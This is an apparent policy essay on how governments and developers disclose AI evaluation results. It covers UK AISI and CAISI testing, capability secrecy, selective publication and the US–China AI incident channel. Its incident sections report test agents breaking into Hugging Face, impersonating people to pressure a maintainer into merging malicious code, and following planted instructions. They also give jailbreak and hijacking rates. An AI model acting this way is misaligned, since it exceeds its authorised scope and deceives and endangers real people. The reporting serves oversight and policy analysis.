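OpenAI was most forthcoming about the flaws of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra was replacing. In one test, it planted an easier but forbidden target next to extremely difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In another, Sol found a simulated message board with improper instructions and followed them in 52% of samples, compared with none for Astra. OpenAI told customers about these weaknesses when it had a better model to offer them.

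### Incidents that outsiders could see

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so the basic facts were public before OpenAI had anything to withhold.

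UK AISI had its own incident later that month, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

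In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it thought several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on someone being vigilant.

The agents had been doing this on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, since 25 July. A member of the public had opened the suspicious code in a protected environment to see what it did. GitHub, the maintainer and this person all had evidence of what had happened, so no official could have kept it secret by classifying the institute's records.

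Incidents show that a model can do something, but are a poor guide to how often it will. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible by legitimate means. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it warned that it couldn't estimate how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

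It then built a safer test based on these real cases, using other language models to simulate the internet so that nothing Astra did could reach a real network. In the first results, given in OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

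The institute's fuller report on 28 September gave a higher rate. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the test. Astra also often treated its surroundings as possibly simulated, so it might behave better when it treats the targets as real.

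The incidents also gave testers a specific behaviour to measure, and within two months the public knew how often a newer American model showed it in tests.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents don't settle the question. It can demand access to the model through the developer's service or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

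CAISI and UK AISI have no power to compel access comparable to the European Commission's under the EU AI Act. If the US government asked a company to keep a model from European testers, the company could have to defy either the US government or the Commission. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so the Commission probably has no authority over a model that only a developer's own staff use.

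The Act also limits what the Commission can publish. Officials and their experts must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as public and national security interests. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under agreements that protect it. Details of how to get past a model's filters would almost certainly stay confidential, and a precise measure of the model's hacking ability might too.

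In the survival calculation, the Commission is therefore a tester with excellent access and a low chance of publishing. If that chance is 2% a year, adding the Commission to the original six lowers the secret's chance of survival only from 26.2% to 25.7%. The Commission's actions could reveal more than its reports, because it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and customers who lost access would know that officials had found something serious.

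### How long a capability secret stays useful

Keeping a closed model's capabilities secret achieves much less once anyone can download and test an equally capable model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag between leading closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February. On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

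The seven-month figure is less certain because UK AISI has only a few simulated networks, and a model with the hacking skills for the next step can still stall in one if it loses track of a long plan. Kimi K3's result does fit the range. In July it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautioned against assuming this because it had measured the lag against models from before the large improvements in April. It also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter.

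A government can use these months to help defenders only if the defenders know about the danger. Suppose a hospital needs three months to replace its most vulnerable systems. If the government warns it when the closed model comes out, the hospital finishes one to four months before criminals can download an equivalent. If the government keeps the finding secret for five months first, the hospital finishes one to four months too late. A private warning would work as well for the hospital as a public one, but officials can't privately warn every organisation with old software.

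UK AISI published some of its own estimates late. Through most of 2025, it estimated from internal tests that the lag was six to ten months, but it didn't publish this figure until July 2026, after the lag had shrunk. In February 2026, it estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. It published the newer estimate in May, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded it.

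If the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long by the time open-weight models catch up to their earlier level. A government with early access can therefore always have some secret about the newest models, even though each secret is soon out of date. This may be enough for an intelligence agency that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but such brief secrecy does little to keep a particular ability from criminals.

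As other models catch up, attacks also become cheaper to attempt. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was much worse at these attacks, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that most AI policy assumes officials can control the products of a small number of companies. Powerful open-weight models, he says, remove this control. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger of open ones, but UK AISI's measurements support his claim that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking.

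### Which findings came out

Broad capability levels were the hardest to keep secret. By the end of September, it was public knowledge that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network and that Astra had broken into a current browser. The American government could still keep the scores and threshold from its classified process secret, but a rival could learn roughly how good American models were at hacking without stealing them.

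Safeguard failures in public products became public less systematically. The American government revealed one on 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order on secret testing, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration's AI policy, Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on 30 June, after progress on its safeguards. The public learned that a jailbreak existed and that officials considered it serious, but not how often it worked.

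The best figures on agent hijacking came from OpenAI. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. CAISI published this kind of result for DeepSeek in 2025 but has not done so in a report devoted to an American model. OpenAI chose to release its results, however, and they showed a large improvement. The survival calculation suggests that weak safeguards in a popular product should soon become public, and many probably do in scattered posts by users. Official refusal rates that buyers can compare across companies are much rarer, because governments have decided not to publish them.

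Testers published findings about what models can do without their filters more often than their small number would suggest. UK AISI and OpenAI each published such findings, and the two institutes did so jointly when they needed an American baseline for Kimi K3. Developers had supplied the access for the British and joint tests. The simple calculation fails here because one developer could have shut out several testers at once by refusing access.

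The abilities of models that developers haven't announced stayed secret much more reliably. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the ones the public knew about. With UK AISI's lag added, a developer has roughly six to nine months before an ability of its unannounced models appears in a model that anyone can download. The institute's main complaint is that the government may not know about unannounced models either, since the testing arrangements in the June order centre on models that a developer plans to release. It wants companies to disclose them to officials, which would still leave the public unaware of them.

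Detailed methods also appear to have stayed secret. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, or describe the exact set-up or how the attacks worked, because the flaws might still be unpatched. It also published only a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards, and shared its most detailed biological attack scenarios only with selected outsiders. No leak of this material has become public, but it could have been stolen without anyone knowing. A spy would have no reason to announce the theft, and the NSA's EternalBlue exploit also looked secure until someone published it.

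Incidents are the main exception. When an agent uses a method on the live internet, the people it targets can keep a copy. After UK AISI's test went wrong, GitHub and the project's maintainer had the malicious code and the messages the agent had written to get it approved.

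## Whether selectively published results can be believed, and what would make them credible

By the autumn of 2026, British and company reports had described serious hazards in American models that CAISI had never described in a report of its own. Readers who noticed this might also doubt CAISI's figures for Chinese models, but those figures could still be accurate if the bias affected only what CAISI chose to publish and not how it measured.

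### What counts as politicization

Officials politicize an evaluation if they would have handled it differently had the model come from another country and everything else been the same. CAISI isn't politicizing an evaluation if it publishes a flaw in a foreign open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies, and would do the same for an American one. A model's country of origin can affect whether officials test it, which results they release, how they describe those results, and whether anyone alters the measurements.

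There is little sign of bias in which models CAISI tests. Its agreements are with American developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under them, far more than its reports on Chinese models. But it doesn't publish a full list of its tests, so outsiders can't check whether it looks for the same problems in American and Chinese models.

CAISI's bias in releasing results is well documented, since the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish covers only Chinese models. Differences in access explain some of this bias, but they don't explain why CAISI has no report devoted to gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

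Officials have also described the results in a partisan way, as Lutnick did with the DeepSeek report. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal.

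No public evidence shows that anyone altered CAISI's measurements, and several details of the V4 Pro evaluation count against that possibility. CAISI gave models the same token budgets on each benchmark and ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It warned that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It gave a reason for leaving out each of the two benchmarks missing from its cost comparison, and it published a cost result that favoured DeepSeek.

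These details make crude falsification unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the testers put equal effort into each model. A tester who spends a month trying to jailbreak one model and an afternoon on another can report both results accurately and still give a false impression. Equal token budgets help with capability tests, but a report on safeguards would also have to disclose how many attacks the testers tried and how long they spent adapting them to each model.

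### How true results can mislead

Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks and calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If two models perform equally well and a tester compares them on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% significance level, each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the domestic model. The tester will therefore find at least one such result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰). He can publish that benchmark and leave out the other 19 without changing any scores.

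One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 20 benchmarks, the tester can divide the 5% threshold by 20 and count only differences that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time. The chance of at least one false difference then falls to just under 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many benchmarks the tester ran.

Another way to make results credible is to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results, as CAISI says it did for V4. Readers currently have to take CAISI's word for it, but CAISI could easily prove such a claim without revealing private tests. Before testing, it could write down its list of benchmarks, add some random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file that produces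 the same one. When CAISI later released the file, anyone could confirm that the list hadn't changed. CAISI could still cheat by publishing hashes of several lists and revealing only the most convenient list, so it would also have to number the hashes and account for all of them.

Luck can't explain the largest gaps CAISI found. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 an estimated 32%. Even if each model had attempted just 100 of the benchmark's 285 challenges, two equally good models would show a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons. The three-point gaps in mathematics could easily be luck, though.

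Committing to benchmarks in advance also doesn't stop a government from choosing which models' results to publish. If two countries have ten models each, the jailbreak rates in both countries might be 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. One government publishes the results for the rival's three worst models, which average 85%, and uses its own three best as reference models, which average 15%. The rival's models then look nearly six times as easy to jailbreak, even though every figure is correct and the tests were identical. There is no public evidence that CAISI has chosen models this way. It has mostly reported on the most capable Chinese models, and capable models don't necessarily have the weakest safeguards.

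Medical researchers have measured how much selective publication can distort the record. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with those that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, three were published as failures, and 11 were published in a form that made them look successful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had worked, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner's team could measure the distortion because the FDA also held the unpublished results, but nobody outside government has a comparable record of CAISI's evaluations.

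So a reader can believe CAISI's jailbreak rates for DeepSeek without concluding that American models in general are well guarded.

### What audiences did with the reports

Some of the best-known government bans on DeepSeek came too early to have resulted from CAISI's work. Taiwan, Texas and Australia restricted official use of DeepSeek in January and February 2025, about eight months before CAISI's first report on it. These governments were mainly worried about where users' data would go, which CAISI doesn't measure when it tests a downloaded copy. Later bans could have drawn on CAISI's findings, but their dates alone wouldn't show it.

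CAISI's warnings haven't obviously deterred developers from using Chinese models. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, American models had 76% of global use in September 2025, when CAISI published its first warning, the DeepSeek report. A year later, Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about three times as many as American ones, according to a column in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, use of Chinese models relative to American ones rose at least ninefold in that year.

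The figures make it hard to argue that official warnings kept developers away from Chinese AI. They don't prove that the reports had no effect, since Chinese models might have grown even faster without them. OpenRouter's users are also a poor guide to what hospitals or banks do, because they can switch models easily and often care about price. CAISI itself gave OpenRouter's users a reason to switch when it reported that V4 was cheaper than similar models.

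American allies have responded in different ways. Britain worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 assessment, so it evidently trusts CAISI's testers enough to put its name to joint work with them. Australia agreed in November 2026 to set up a dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Neither decision shows whether British or Australian officials believe CAISI's figures. A government can accept that Chinese models are easy to jailbreak and still want to discuss the problem with China.

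Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. This suggests that Chinese officials also take the hacking abilities of domestic models seriously, whatever they think of the American reports.

In a 1951 psychology experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles but varied the named source. An article on nuclear submarines, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Readers changed their opinions more when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because they remembered the claim but no longer connected it with its source. If the same applies to reports of AI hazards, sceptical readers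 might discount a report from Washington when it comes out but believe it a month later.

In 1966, Elaine Walster and colleagues found in experiments that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, against his own interest, and was much less persuasive when he argued for giving them less. By the same logic, one embarrassing report on an American model might do more for CAISI's credibility than another careful report on a Chinese one. The experiments didn't involve AI or government testers. A closer test would show buyers the same jailbreak rate for the same unnamed model, but vary which country they were told the developer was from and which government they were told had published the figure.

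### One publication rule for every country's models

The most direct remedy is to apply the same publication rule to models from every country. For example, CAISI could publish jailbreaking and hijacking rates for every model above a certain level of use within 90 days of its release. If it withheld a result, it would have to give a reason from a short list, such as an unpatched flaw. It would also keep a public register of completed tests, including those with withheld results.

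This addresses the bias in what CAISI releases. It also lets readers interpret CAISI's silence, because they would know it had run a test. CAISI could begin with closed models already on sale, since it can measure their refusal rates through an ordinary account.

The rule's main drawback is that developers who expect a bad public result may stop giving CAISI access. Congress could require access, but CAISI would then lose some of the goodwill that helps it find and fix flaws quickly. A compromise would be to leave private pre-release work under the current agreements and apply the rule only to the released product.

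Publication rules can also favor one country without naming it. If everything about open-weight models had to be published but closed-model results could be published only with consent, the rules would reproduce the current pattern, because the first would apply mostly to Chinese developers and the second would protect mostly American ones. One way to check a proposed rule is to apply it to models from the past two years and see whose results it would have released.

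A rule offers little protection if officials can suspend it with a phone call. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director by late November 2026, after a series of technology outages. The former director had reportedly been among those who told CAISI in June to stop publishing. A successor could lift the halt just as informally and later reimpose it.

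### Named reference models

Naming the reference models takes little effort, and it would fix the problem in the Kimi K3 assessment, which gave an average for American models without naming them. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI gave each model's name and its reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. Anyone trying to replicate the results needs both, because the same model can score very differently on its highest and lowest settings.

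Developers may object that naming the best hacking model shows criminals which one to use. The objection is weak when a company already advertises that ability, and stronger when it has supplied an unreleased version. If CAISI accepts the objection, it could label the models A, B and C and publish a separate score for each, so that readers can at least see whether one model accounts for most of the average.

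A tester can name the models it compares and still choose flattering comparisons. To prevent this, CAISI would need a fixed rule, such as always including the most widely used closed model and the most widely used open-weight model from each country. Every safeguard table would then include an American open-weight model, which would help readers separate the effect of open weights from the effect of nationality.

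### Tests with a second government

If two governments run a test together, neither can alter a score unless the other agrees or is deceived. A partner with less at stake commercially may also object to slanted wording. The British institute's record of publishing on American models makes it a better partner than a government that always follows Washington.

Joint testing can reduce how much reaches the public. Suppose two governments each independently choose to publish 60% of their shared findings. If both must agree, 36% are published, compared with 84% if either can publish alone. A joint testing agreement should therefore let each partner publish its own results after a fixed delay, even if the other objects.

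Britain also depends on American developers for early access, and the only joint assessment in 2026 was of a Chinese model. A more demanding arrangement would have American and Chinese institutes agree on a test of jailbreaking and hijacking, each run it on gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model, and publish all four sets of results on the same day. Both models can be downloaded, so neither side would have to reveal anything secret. If the institutes disagreed about a model, outsiders could rerun the test to see which was right.

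The two governments could draw part of the method from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which connects government testing institutes and, according to NIST, has published a list of key practices and open questions. Common practices make it easier to compare institutes' scores and harder to excuse a strange method. But they govern how institutes measure, and an institute could follow them perfectly while publishing only results about foreign models. China was not among the network's founding members in 2024, so Chinese developers have some reason to see its methods as their competitors'.

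### Independent replication

The security company Irregular's tests of Kimi K3 show what outside testers can add. Irregular ran its own copy of the model through three sets of hacking tests, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on Atomic Tasks, which are short technical problems such as forging a certificate or exploiting a memory error. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, where an attack has many stages and the model has to keep track of passwords, systems and failed attempts. GLM-5.2 had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real products, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

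This agrees with the government assessment in ranking K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. It also supports the estimated lag. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, and K3, released in July, did so perhaps four to six months later.

Irregular used different tests from the government's, so it didn't strictly replicate the result. Agreement between different tests is good evidence that K3's ranking doesn't depend on one benchmark, but it can't confirm the exact ExploitBench score. Irregular's published account also gives no overall scores for the three suites, and Irregular isn't disinterested, since it tests models for OpenAI. But it emphasized that the gap on long attacks may be closing, whereas the government assessment reassured people in Washington who feared that it had already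 closed.

Replication mainly protects against altered or mistaken measurements. It doesn't produce the missing reports on American models, and outsiders can't repeat tests of closed models with the filters turned off unless the developer helps. Replication can be expensive even for open-weight models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Just holding them in memory would take 20 Nvidia H200s, a chip that CAISI used to run V4 and that has 141 gigabytes of memory.

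Private tests are even harder to replicate, because publishing the questions would spoil them. NIST is launching a sequestered testbed, an isolated environment for researchers. If outsiders could run models on hidden questions there, they could check scores on private benchmarks like PortBench. China's proposed export controls could also hinder replication by cutting off foreign researchers' access to the weights of the most capable Chinese models.

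### A public summary with a restricted annex

Some results need to stay secret, and officials can separate them from the rest. The public part of a report could give the model's name, the kinds of test, the number of attempts and the success rates in broad ranges. A restricted annex for cleared officials and affected companies could contain working attacks and precise scores. For example, if a model can break into a particular type of water pump controller, water companies need the details, and the public needs to know that officials have warned those companies.

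This makes it harder to justify withholding an entire report because of one dangerous detail. It also takes staff time, which CAISI is short of, and officials can still move embarrassing findings into the annex. The Huawei board avoided suspicion of doing so by having no annex, but that isn't realistic for tests of unpatched software.

Someone outside the testing office therefore has to compare the summary with the annex. A congressional committee or a partner government could read the annex and state whether the summary omits any major finding it could safely include. Publishing a hash of the annex would also let historians confirm after declassification that nobody had rewritten it, though it wouldn't show that the summary was fair.

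### Notice before publication

Advance notice gives developers time to correct mistakes and repair safeguards. CAISI has given OpenAI and Anthropic such notice, but there is no public sign that it has done the same for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Its comparisons would be fairer if it gave every developer the same 30 days' notice before publishing a safeguard finding. CAISI could report the failure rate before and after any repair, so that a quick fix wouldn't hide the original failure.

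The notice period has to end automatically, because otherwise a developer could keep the report unpublished indefinitely by promising a repair every month. Giving notice is also a security risk if a government learns the details through its own developer. China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products require makers to report them to the industry ministry within two days. If regulators applied these rules to AI models, the details of a flaw reported privately to DeepSeek could reach the Chinese state before users had any protection. Britain's exception for nationally significant Huawei flaws was a reasonable answer to this risk, and an American office could adopt it and still give notice in ordinary cases.

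Thirty days' notice would be too long for many capability findings. It would have delayed the Kimi K3 assessment until well after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Two or three days to check the facts would be enough for such findings, because the developer has no flaw to fix.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing began a different kind of disclosure, to each other. They held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

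ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The dialogue between the two governments is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", with another meeting in November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for the technology and claimed that the leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese statement, however, calls it AI throughout.

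Neither text defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel, lists what each side will share, or commits either government to publish anything. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in the other country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A chatbot that is easy to jailbreak would not fit either description.

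A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, by 李 and 赫德林, points out that no American federal law explicitly requires such reporting. Some states have passed reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce one.

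One recent near miss involved a government's own use of AI. According to a CNN story recounted by Huxiu's columnist, American special forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 after an analyst used an AI chatbot to produce a report that wrongly claimed the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst noticed the mistake at the last moment. The columnist suspects that CNN's story, published two days before the first dialogue, helped bring about the channel, but neither government has connected the two.

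The channel also depends on whether each side believes the other. Suppose an American AI agent disrupts a Chinese power station, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that this was an accident or an attack. Washington calls to report an accident. If Beijing believes that Washington would falsely report an accident after 90% of deliberate attacks, the call raises its estimate of an accident only from 50% to 53%. If it believes that Washington would do so after only 10% of attacks, the estimate rises to 91%. Beijing is more likely to expect a false report if Washington publishes only the hazards in Chinese models. It would be more likely to believe a call from an office that had openly reported failures in American models.

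Before the November meetings, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange could lead to shared tests of the kind described earlier, but he didn't mention publishing results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

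Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how this would work or how anyone would check compliance.

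The two sides scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December no outcome had become public, and there was no sign that the incident channel had opened. Relations over AI had meanwhile worsened in other ways. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's commerce ministry complained about new limits on renting computing power abroad and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
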